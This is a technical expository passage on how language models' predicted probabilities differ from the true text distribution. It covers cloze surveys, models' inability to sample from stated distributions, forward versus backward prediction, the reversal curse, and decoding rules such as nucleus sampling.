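*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six open models trained on ordinary data. Without further training, the researchers prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model, and did this for 40 different hidden Markov models. Most predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. Linear regression recovered the optimal beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of one belief with that of another, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but substituting random beliefs had no such effect.

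The output was less accurate than these figures might suggest. On four representative machines, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an optimal predictor that sees only the last 4 to 11 symbols. Its internal layers usually contained enough information for better predictions than it made. Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other machines. According to earlier work cited in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a network can pass tests of this kind and still track the state incoherently.

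### Forty people and one passage

Human text has no known source, but asking many people to continue the same passage gives partial information about P. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 55 English passages of about 50 words each. About 40 people had supplied the next word for each of 2,687 beginnings of these passages. The paper compared the frequencies of their answers with words sampled from GPT-2, BLOOM (an open model with 176 billion parameters) and ChatGPT, using random subsets of 669 beginnings for BLOOM and 500 for ChatGPT. It measured the differences by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common.

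| Compared with people's answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Half of the people, against the other half | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 after further training on similar passages | 0.66 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, 40 separate requests | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, one request for 40 words | 0.82 |

The distance of 0.42 between the two halves comes from chance, since both belong to the same group of people. A model could achieve a lower distance. If a passage had twenty equally popular next words, two groups of twenty people would differ by 0.51 on average, but a model with exactly the right probabilities would differ from a group of forty by only 0.26 on average. The comparison with 0.42 therefore probably understates the models' error.

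GPT-2 did better where the text left little choice, such as in the middle of a fixed phrase, and did worst where people gave many different answers. Newer studies find a similar pattern with another set of human answers. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports a rank correlation of at most 0.452 between people's answer frequencies and model probabilities, with larger errors for improbable words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that models also give probabilities to words that no participant guessed, which a small survey can't do.

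The survey doesn't quite measure P. Suppose half of the participants say "tea" and half say "coffee". Each person may be certain of their answer, or everyone may find both words equally likely and pick one at random. The survey gives the same result in both cases because each person answers only once. Participants may also give the word they consider most likely instead of drawing one at random. If all 40 think "tea" is 60% likely and answer "tea", its frequency in the survey is 100%, although it would follow only 60% of the time in real texts.

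The author of the passage usually knew what would come next. A model trained on text has to predict what the writers of such passages would put there, and those writers may differ from survey volunteers. Ilia and Aziz treat all answers as independent draws from one distribution, but acknowledge that they can't easily verify this assumption.

Their own results suggest that the difference matters. When they compared confidence in the top word with how often the author had written it, the average gap was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for the people's answer frequencies. They take this as evidence that the standard calibration measure is unreliable. Small samples probably inflate the human figure, but a model can also predict authors well and still predict survey answers poorly.

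### Drawing from a stated distribution

An experimenter can also give a model the target distribution in the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of requests. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

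Describing a distribution and drawing from it depend on a model's next-token probabilities after different prompts. Suppose A has a probability of 70%. When asked "How likely is A?", a good model gives the token for 70% a probability near 1. When asked for a draw, it has to give "A" a probability of 0.7. A model can therefore describe the distribution correctly but fail to draw from it correctly.

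Checking answers one at a time can't correct the error, because both A and B are valid draws. If training instead rewards a model for guessing an outcome that is A 70% of the time, always answering A succeeds 70% of the time. Answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time succeeds only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This may be one reason trained assistants favour the more likely option.

Decoding rules can't correct probabilities that are this far off. Sampling A and B at 70:30 requires their log-probabilities to differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 nats. For some of the targets, GPT-4o's two leading answers differed by more than 14 nats. Reducing 14 nats to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

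Other models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 draws each. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When asked to simulate a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7, most were off by about 0.3, the same error as a model that always answers 1. The models did better when they wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply, and the best passed on 40% of the distributions. But those draws aren't independent, since the models could adjust later draws to balance earlier ones.

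Frontier models from later in 2026 show the same behaviour. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a researcher told models to choose between two actions with given probabilities. Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier one, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. People tend to match such probabilities instead.

Base models sample from a target distribution somewhat more accurately than assistants do. Jang and colleagues compared three pairs, each a base model and its assistant, on five distributions. The average distance from the target was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the assistants. A perfect sampler would score about 0.04 with the same number of draws. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asks models to pick a number and computes the probability of each answer directly, which avoids sampling error. In all 15 pairs, the assistant's distribution was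 further from uniform than its base model's, and one assistant gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000.

Base models don't choose numbers uniformly on this task either. They choose the first or last number in the range only 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number in between. If people who answer such requests also avoid the ends of the range, a perfect sampler of human text would do the same and fail a test of uniformity. An assistant that answers 42 most of the time probably matches neither a uniform distribution nor the distribution of human answers.

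The gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it affects simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different people, and the average distance between the results and real survey data was 0.46. When they asked the model directly for the distribution of answers, the average distance fell to 0.22.

### Ways to improve the draws

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested language models on 101 biased coins, with 100 draws for each coin. Llama-3.1-70B's average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Longer reasoning before the answer did not help consistently across models.

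They then tried rejection sampling, in which a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to accept the result. For a target of 30% ones, the model should accept every 0 and three sevenths of the 1s. Accepted 0s then make up 1/2 of all flips and accepted 1s make up 3/14, so the share of 1s among accepted results is (3/14)/(1/2 + 3/14) = 0.3. The model still has to accept 1s at the right rate, but the program supplies part of the randomness. Averaged over four ways of wording the prompt, Llama's error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. With 100 draws per coin, a perfect sampler would still have an average error of about 0.03.

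*String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes that the model first write a random string and then derive its choice from that string. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the characters in such strings are biased.

Training can change the probabilities directly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, have a model produce a group of draws for each prompt and reward each draw by

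2 × (target share of its outcome − share of that outcome among the other draws)

If a fair coin comes up heads in 49 of 64 draws, each head gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 48/63) = −0.52 and each tail gets 2 × (0.5 − 14/63) = 0.56, so training makes tails more likely. Before training, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin whose true probability of heads was 0.005. Training reduced this to 0.041, still about eight times the correct value. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) finds that training on known distributions also improves open-ended random choices, though some models lose other abilities.

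A model with access to a random number generator doesn't need to produce the randomness itself. In the experiments for *Do Language Models Mix?*, the three frontier models used one in all 1,080 decisions where it was available.

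## Text read backwards and products to be factored

The true probabilities of human text are unknown, but every probability distribution must obey certain rules, and checking a model against these rules is another way to find its errors. One of the rules concerns the direction in which text is read.

### The same probability in both directions

The chain rule usually builds the probability of a text from the first word to the last, but it works just as well from last to first:

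Pr(w₁ … w_T) = Pr(w_T) × Pr(w_{T−1} | w_T) × … × Pr(w₁ | w₂ … w_T)

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 entries of the multiplication table, all equally likely and with products written as two digits. When 3 × 4 = 12 is read forwards, each factor has a probability of 1/9, and the product is then certain. When it is read backwards, the 2 comes first, and 12 of the 81 entries end in 2. Four of those 12 have a product that starts with 1, and only one of the four has 4 as its second factor, so the first factor is then certain.

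| Direction | Probability of 3 × 4 = 12 |
|---|---|
| Forwards | 1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 1/81 |
| Backwards | 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/81 |

The uncertainty sits in different places, but the total is the same. Suppose we train one model to predict the next token (Q→) and another to predict the previous one (Q←). The entropy H(P) is part of both losses, so it cancels when we subtract them:

loss(Q←) − loss(Q→) = KL(P‖Q←) − KL(P‖Q→)

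If the losses differ, at least one of the models is not P. KL divergence can't be negative, so the model with the higher loss has a divergence at least as large as the gap. Equal losses don't show that either model is P, because both could be equally wrong.

This test needs two models because computing backward probabilities from a forward model is impractical. Finding the probability that a text ends in "love" would mean adding up the probabilities of every text with that ending, which *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes as computationally intractable. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the equality to any fixed order of the tokens and concludes that testing it requires sibling models, each trained in a different order.

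Shannon knew that the entropy is the same in both directions. He also tried reverse prediction with a human reader, using two samples of 101 letters. The reader's first guess was right for 70 letters forwards and 66 backwards. Four letters forwards and nine backwards took more than eight guesses. The reader found guessing backwards much harder, but the difference of four correct first guesses is well within chance, since its standard error is about seven.

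### The arrow of time in trained models

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered Common Crawl text, identical except that one read every passage in reverse. Their main models were the size of GPT-2 Medium, read 256 tokens at a time, and trained on about 27 billion tokens. In English, the forward model reached a loss of 2.880 nats per token and the backward model 2.902. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862.

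| Parameters | Extra loss backwards, English | Extra loss backwards, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | 0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 0.10% | 0.63% |
| 55.6 million | 0.26% | 1.64% |
| 162 million | 0.49% | 2.07% |
| 405 million | 0.76% | 2.65% |

Six other languages had gaps between 0.9% and 2.4% at the largest of these sizes. Another pair of English models differed by 0.61%, so small differences between languages mean little. Two older types of network also did better forwards, except for their smallest English versions. The researchers also reversed the letters of the Greek and French texts and built new tokenizers from the result. The gap didn't change, which ruled out the tokenizer as the cause.

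The English gap of 0.022 nats per token adds up to about 8 bits over a 256-token passage, and the French gap to about 27 bits. The backward models therefore diverge from P by at least that much. Direction still accounts for only a small part of a model's error, because even Chinchilla, a far larger model, diverges by 0.16 to 0.23 nats per token according to the scaling-law fits.

The gap also grew when the researchers lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens. A model that sees only pairs of tokens just has to learn how common each pair is, which is equally easy in both directions. The asymmetry must therefore involve relations between more distant words.

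Papadopoulos and colleagues explain it by noting that a simple rule often has a complicated inverse. Suppose a text consists of ten random bits x₁ to x₁₀ followed by ten bits y₁ to y₁₀, where y₁ = x₁ and every later yᵢ is 1 if xᵢ differs from xᵢ₋₁ and 0 otherwise. A forward model can predict each y from at most two earlier bits. A backward model processes the y's first and needs all ten of them to predict x₁₀, the first x it reaches.

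They suggest that languages change in ways that are simple for people who hear words in order, because speakers could not teach each other anything more complicated. In a test with artificial codes, they trained forward and backward models until the models had learned a code perfectly, then changed six bits of the code's rule and trained for another 400 steps. The forward model's loss was then 0.367 and the backward model's 0.387. This result supports the idea that small changes are easier to learn in the direction in which they are simple. It doesn't show that human languages evolved this way, and the theory doesn't explain why the gap is more than three times as large in French as in English.

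### A product before its factors

A person who has picked the primes 53 and 61 can multiply them and write "3233 = 53 × 61". A model predicting this text from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor 3233 to predict the rest.

Suppose the writer picks two different two-digit primes at random and always puts the smaller one first. There are 21 such primes and 210 pairs, so each text carries log₂ 210 = 7.7 bits. Whether the text is "53 × 61 = 3233" or "3233 = 53 × 61", the side written first carries all 7.7 bits and the other side adds none, because the factors determine the product and no other pair gives the same product.

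A predictor with unlimited computing power therefore gives "53" a probability of 1. It could divide 3233 by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and the sixteenth prime it tried would be 53. A predictor that can estimate sizes but can't divide exactly can only narrow the options. The larger prime is at most 97, so the smaller one must be at least 3233/97 ≈ 33.3, and it must also be below √3233 ≈ 56.9. This leaves 37, 41, 43, 47 and 53. If the predictor gives each of them a probability of 1/5, it loses 2.3 bits on this word, even though the product fully determines it.

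This loss comes from a lack of computation. A model that was never trained on a railway timetable loses bits on the departure times because it lacks the information, and more computation would not help. We can tell the two apart by asking whether someone with the same information and unlimited time could predict better. Entropy measures only the uncertainty that would remain for such a person. Any loss from a lack of computation is part of the KL divergence, even if the corpus contains everything needed to learn division.

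Papadopoulos and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000, each pair followed by its product. They also trained a backward model, which saw the product first, then the larger prime, then the smaller one. The table gives the losses in nats:

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
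| Forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Lowest possible backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible but had not fully learned to multiply. The backward model was poor at recognising which numbers are products of two primes, and got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Once it had the larger prime, it almost always found the smaller one.

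Factoring numbers of this size is easy for an ordinary program, which has fewer than 10,000 primes to try. The experiment therefore shows what one network learned to do without intermediate steps, and is little evidence of how hard factoring is in principle. Multiplying two 300-digit primes still takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product. A predictor without such a method would have a loss of close to 1,000 bits on the factors.

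*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also uses products of primes as an example. It calls the unpredictability that remains when computing time is limited "time-bounded entropy". Unlike ordinary entropy, it can depend on the order of the text. The paper proves this for certain one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It also finds that chess data are harder to predict in reverse order.

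Bayes' theorem requires that Pr(x) × Pr(y | x) = Pr(y) × Pr(x | y). The paper shows that no efficient model that fits a one-way function in the easy direction can satisfy this equation. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, any model that has to answer in a reasonable time will be somewhat inconsistent between the two directions.

### Texts that efficient models can't predict

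An earlier result covers all efficient next-token models. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, call a model efficient if its computing time and parameter count grow no faster than some power of the text's length. They put no limit on training data or training compute.

Their proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that for some problems whose solutions are quick to check, no efficient procedure can always tell whether a solution exists, even with a moderately long list of hints prepared in advance for each problem size. A model's trained parameters correspond to the hints. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

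The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One formula in the paper is "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)", and 1101 is a solution, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A text of n symbols gets a weight of (1/3)^(n+1) if the solution is correct and zero if it isn't. Anyone can compute this weight quickly by inserting the values into the formula.

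Predicting the next symbol is much harder. Suppose we want to know whether a formula F has a solution. We add a new first variable B and form G, "not B, or F". G always has a solution, because B can be false, but it has a solution with B true only if F has one. The symbol after the text of G is the value of B, so the probability that it is 1 (true) is above zero exactly when F has a solution. We could therefore use an efficient model with the correct next-token probabilities to determine efficiently whether any formula has a solution, which contradicts the assumption.

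Lin and colleagues also prove that no efficient model can assign zero probability to exactly the right texts, or approximate all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. But their example makes long formulas extremely rare. There are at most 2ⁿ texts of n symbols, so the total weight of these texts is below (2/3)ⁿ. A model could fail on all the hard cases and still have an average loss very close to the minimum.

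*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) describes texts on which every efficient next-token model has an average loss far above the entropy. Each text is the output of a pseudorandom generator followed by its seed. The generator is a program that expands a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The seed determines the whole text, so the entropy is only n bits, but for large n the average loss is at least about n bits higher.

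The model can't predict the first 2n bits much better than random ones. If it usually gave the generator's outputs a clearly higher probability than random strings, we could use that probability to tell them apart, and by definition no efficient test can do so. The model therefore uses about 2n bits to encode a string that contains n bits of information.

Writing the seed first removes the problem, because the model gives each bit of the seed a probability of one half, then runs the generator and predicts the rest with certainty. A compression program can store either version in n bits by keeping only the seed, since it can read the whole text before encoding it. Some human texts have this structure, such as published cryptographic keys, but they probably make up a tiny share of any corpus.

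### Working before the answer

Lin and colleagues also describe a remedy, which is to let the model write a hidden string before the visible text. For example, it could write "53, 61" in hidden tokens, multiply, and then show "3233 = 53 × 61". This produces texts with the right probabilities and never requires factoring. If z stands for the hidden string and x for the visible text, then

Q(x) = Σ Q(z) × Q(x | z)

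where the sum runs over all hidden strings. Drawing a text is still easy, but computing its probability may not be, because the number of possible hidden strings is enormous. We may therefore be unable to compute the model's loss exactly. The hidden string also has to come before the text. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden symbols at the end add no power.

If a user has already typed "3233 =", the model can no longer choose the factors first. Hidden working still helps, because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token and extra tokens give it more steps. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) describes a formal version of this, in which a model can write empty symbols to gain computation steps without adding to its text. Factoring 3233 by trying primes in order takes sixteen divisions, which fit easily into hidden working. For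 a product of two 300-digit primes, the working would be impossibly long with any known method.

With hidden working, the probabilities for the next visible word depend on the working that the model has just sampled. Suppose the model finds the factors in 90% of its attempts and otherwise picks one of the five candidates at random. The probability of "53" is then 1 or 0.2 in any single attempt, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 overall.

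More careful calculation can also make a model's output less like human text. If 5% of people who complete "3233 =" in their homework make a mistake, a perfect sampler of homework should make one 5% of the time, but a model that checks every division would almost never make one.

### Whether prediction takes more than human ability

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky builds an argument around texts that are easy to write but hard to predict. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a list on the internet that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves, and he also mentions pairs of a hash and its source text. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to turn back into it. Someone making up a realistic pair only has to do the easy calculation, but predicting the second half from the first requires reversing it.

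His other examples are less mathematical. People spend hours writing texts that a model has to predict word by word with little computation, and predicting another person's mistakes takes more skill than making them. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

This claim is largely right about an ideal model. A perfect language model would have to give the correct probabilities after every possible opening of a text, including one that states the product of two enormous primes just before its factors, and no person can do that. But if factoring such products is as hard as it seems, no efficient model can do it either. Yudkowsky himself writes that GPT models obviously won't succeed with large primes.

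Some of his examples also mix up a lack of computation with a lack of information. He mentions news reports of events no one could have foreseen, and a mind that gives a 20% probability to a nonsense word someone is about to invent. If the earlier text doesn't contain enough information to predict the event or the word, even a perfect model would give it a low probability. Nobody knows how far a person's earlier writing determines the next word they make up.

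For trained models, the argument shows only that loss can still fall beyond human level. Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defend it in this form. Another objects that the argument is about the models' task, although the title is about the models themselves. The guessing experiments showed that trained models do predict tokens better than people.

Superhuman skills may also lower the loss very little. Suppose one token in a million is a prime factor that adds ten bits of loss. Learning to factor would then lower the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. The gap between reading English forwards and backwards is about 0.03 bits, or 3,000 times as much. For a network of limited size, almost any improvement in predicting ordinary prose would lower the loss more than learning to factor. One commenter also said the question was academic by 2024, because developers were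 by then training models on much more than human text.

### Several token lists for one text

Another consistency check is how a model divides a text's probability among the token lists that spell it. The text's probability is the sum of theirs, and a perfect model would put all of it on the standard split. The smallest GPT-2 often fails this check, as its impossible splits showed.

Even a model that passes can give odd answers if a user stops in the middle of a word. Suppose 90 out of 100 texts starting with the letters "th" begin with the single token "the", and the other ten begin with the tokens "th" and "wart". Someone who sees only the letters "th" should expect an "e" next with probability 0.9. But if the tokenizer turns those letters into the token "th", a perfect model gives "wart" a probability of 1, because the standard split never has the token "th" before "e". This is correct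 for the tokens the model received, but to continue the letters correctly, a program would also have to consider longer tokens that start with "th".

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also be inconsistent about facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about people, each worded in 30 ways. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".

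| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a prompt contained a description that had always followed the name in training, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But they could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

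People often state the same fact both as "A is B" and as "B is A", so under P, finding one order in a corpus should make the other more probable. The models failed to learn this regularity. Their failure doesn't violate the chain rule, because the two orders are different texts, and a distribution can give them unrelated probabilities.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases. When asked to name the parent's child for the pairs it had got right, it succeeded in only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For instance, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. The researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, so they treat this result as tentative.

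Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because many facts are rare in any corpus. They trained models on each text both forwards and in reverse, keeping the words within names in their normal order, and this greatly improved answers to reversed questions. The training task also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in missing passages, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

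These results come from models several generations old, and the largest models in the arrow-of-time experiments were no bigger than GPT-2 XL. They don't show how large either effect is in the models of 2026. Current assistants can also use hidden reasoning to get around a missing reverse link. Asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could list famous actors, recall each one's mother, and stop when the name matches. Like trial division, this search uses only the easy direction, and it works as long as the list of candidates is short enough.

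## Choosing words from GPT-2

A language model needs a decoding rule to turn its probabilities into text, however consistent those probabilities are. With GPT-2 in 2019, sampling exactly from Q often produced incoherent text, while always taking the most probable token produced endless repetition. Engineers have since mostly used rules between these two.

### Rules for picking the next word

Suppose a text begins "She opened the" and the vocabulary has only eight words. The last two words make no sense here, but the model still gives them some probability.

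| Next word | Model | Greedy | Top-k (k = 3) | Nucleus (p = 0.9) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.40 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| window | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| letter | 0.14 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| box | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| gate | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| umbrella | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| of | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

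Greedy decoding takes the most probable word every time. The other three rules are forms of truncation. They remove words from the bottom of the list, divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, and draw from the result. They differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable words, here "door", "window" and "letter". Their probabilities add up to 0.74, so "door" rises to 0.40/0.74 = 0.54.
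- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds up probabilities from the top until the sum reaches p. The first four words reach 0.84 and "gate" brings the sum to 0.91, so the rule keeps five words.
- Min-p multiplies the highest probability by a fixed fraction and keeps every word at least as probable as the result. Here the threshold is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which "umbrella" passes and "of" does not.

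The number of plausible next words varies. Dozens could follow "She opened the", but hardly more than one could follow "the United States of", so no fixed k suits both. Nucleus sampling and min-p both adjust how many words they keep, but in different ways. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows in which the next word should be "light". Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 cut the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 still kept enough words to cover 90% of the probability, so about 40% of its draws would go to words below the top six. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 kept only "light" and "sunlight".

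Beam search looks for a text that is probable as a whole. With a width of 16, it repeatedly extends each of 16 partial texts by every possible token and keeps the 16 most probable results. It isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text, but it usually finds a more probable one than greedy decoding.

### Five thousand passages for each rule

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared all of these rules except min-p on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 5,000 passages for each rule. Each prompt was the opening of a web document held out from training, at most 40 tokens long, and the model continued it for up to 200 tokens.

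Holtzman and colleagues also tried a prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a sentence about researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. Unaltered sampling turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who say "Lunch, marge." In a story about stranded whales, it produced a made-up animal called the "umidauda". They called such bland, repetitive or incoherent output "degeneration".

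They then measured how far each rule's output was from human text:

| Text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop | Zipf coefficient | Overlap between passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.93 | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | 1.00 | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.94 | 0.44 | – |
| Randomised beam search, width 16 | 19.20 | 0.32% | 0.91 | 0.28 | – |
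| Unaltered sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Perplexity here measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts each text. The best value is that of human text, and lower values are worse. If Q were equal to P, the model's average loss would be H(P) on both its own samples and human text. The overlap column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases each passage shares with the others. The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words. A passage counts as stuck in a loop if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times.

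Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop, compared with about one in 350 human passages. Unaltered sampling roughly matched human text on loops and word frequencies, but it drew too many improbable words. Its perplexity was almost twice that of human text, and its tokens averaged 4.5 bits each, 0.9 bits more than human tokens.

Nucleus sampling came closest overall, though top-k with k = 640 was not far behind. The match in perplexity is partly due to tuning, since perplexity rises and falls with p. HUSE, in the last column, tests whether a classifier can separate human from model text using the model's probabilities and people's ratings of 200 passages per rule. Higher values mean the classifier has more trouble telling them apart. With real truncation, both top-k and nucleus sampling scored nearly 0, because the classifier could identify any human text that contained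 a removed token. The researchers therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution back in before computing the scores, so the 0.97 doesn't describe nucleus sampling as people use it.

### The most probable text is not typical

It may seem odd that searching for more probable text makes it worse. The reason is that the most probable text is not typical, as the coin that lands heads 90% of the time showed. The same holds for a coin that lands heads only 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the single likeliest sequence is still all heads:

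| | One such sequence | Number of sequences | All of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10^−23 | 1 | 6.5 × 10^−23 |
| 60 heads and 40 tails | 5.9 × 10^−30 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 0.08 |

The sequence of all heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But the typical sequences, those with between 50 and 70 heads, have a total probability of 97%.

A greedy decoder predicting 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 writes "heads" every time. Each choice is the best guess for that toss, but the sequence has no tails, where a real one would have about forty. Similarly, writers choose a less obvious word fairly often, so a decoder that always picks the most likely word produces text that is far more predictable than human writing.

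The coin also helps explain why such text repeats itself, since the same choice in the same situation has the same result. In GPT-2 a feedback loop makes this worse. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made it more probable for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. Suppose that, after a few repetitions, every token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.99. Another repetition then carries about 0.15 bits of information, while ten tokens of human text carry 36 bits on average, so a search for probable text will select the repetition.

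After several repetitions, the high probability of another may even be correct. A web page that contains the same line four times in a row probably contains it a fifth time. But greedy decoding keeps producing this kind of text, which people rarely write.

A text can also get a high probability by stopping early. If the end token has a probability of one in a thousand, ending the text takes 10 bits, fewer than three ordinary tokens take. When Holtzman and colleagues increased the width of the beam search to 64 or more on the unicorn prompt, the model ended the text immediately.

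"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" suggests that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, a principle of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. It therefore doubts that larger models would solve the problem. The doubt is justified, but Grice's principle isn't needed to explain why. A biased coin has nothing to communicate, yet its most probable sequence over many flips, the likelier side every time, is atypical. Similarly, even a perfect language model would write unusual text if we always took its most probable token.

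### How a low loss permits bad samples

Unaltered sampling doesn't have this problem, because its output is typical of Q. As Ahmed and Singh (2026) point out in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, this output can still be atypical of the true distribution, P. If the samples are bad, Q must differ from P, even though GPT-2 had a very low loss for its time.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain how the two can go together. Their subject was models of images, but the argument works for any distribution. Suppose G is a good model and N produces noise, and we mix them in the proportion 1 to 99:

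Q(x) = 0.01 G(x) + 0.99 N(x)

Out of every 100 samples, 99 are noise. But Q(x) is never smaller than 0.01 G(x), so

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln G(x) + ln 100

The mixture costs at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats more than the good model for a whole text, however long it is. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.0046 nats per token. The lower of the two scaling-law estimates put Chinchilla's remaining divergence at 0.16 nats per token, about 35 times as much. A loss like Chinchilla's therefore can't rule out that nearly all samples are noise. (The machine that reprints its corpus is the opposite case, with good samples and a bad loss.)

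This mixture doesn't describe GPT-2, however, because GPT-2 went wrong even with a prompt from a real document, while such a prompt would make the mixture continue almost exactly as G would. Suppose N picks each token at random from 50,000, and G gives a typical real token a probability of 1/10. By Bayes' rule, one real token multiplies the odds in favour of G by 5,000, raising them from 1:99 to about 50:1. A second real token raises them to about 250,000:1. Theis and colleagues make the same point about tasks such as filling in the missing part of an image.

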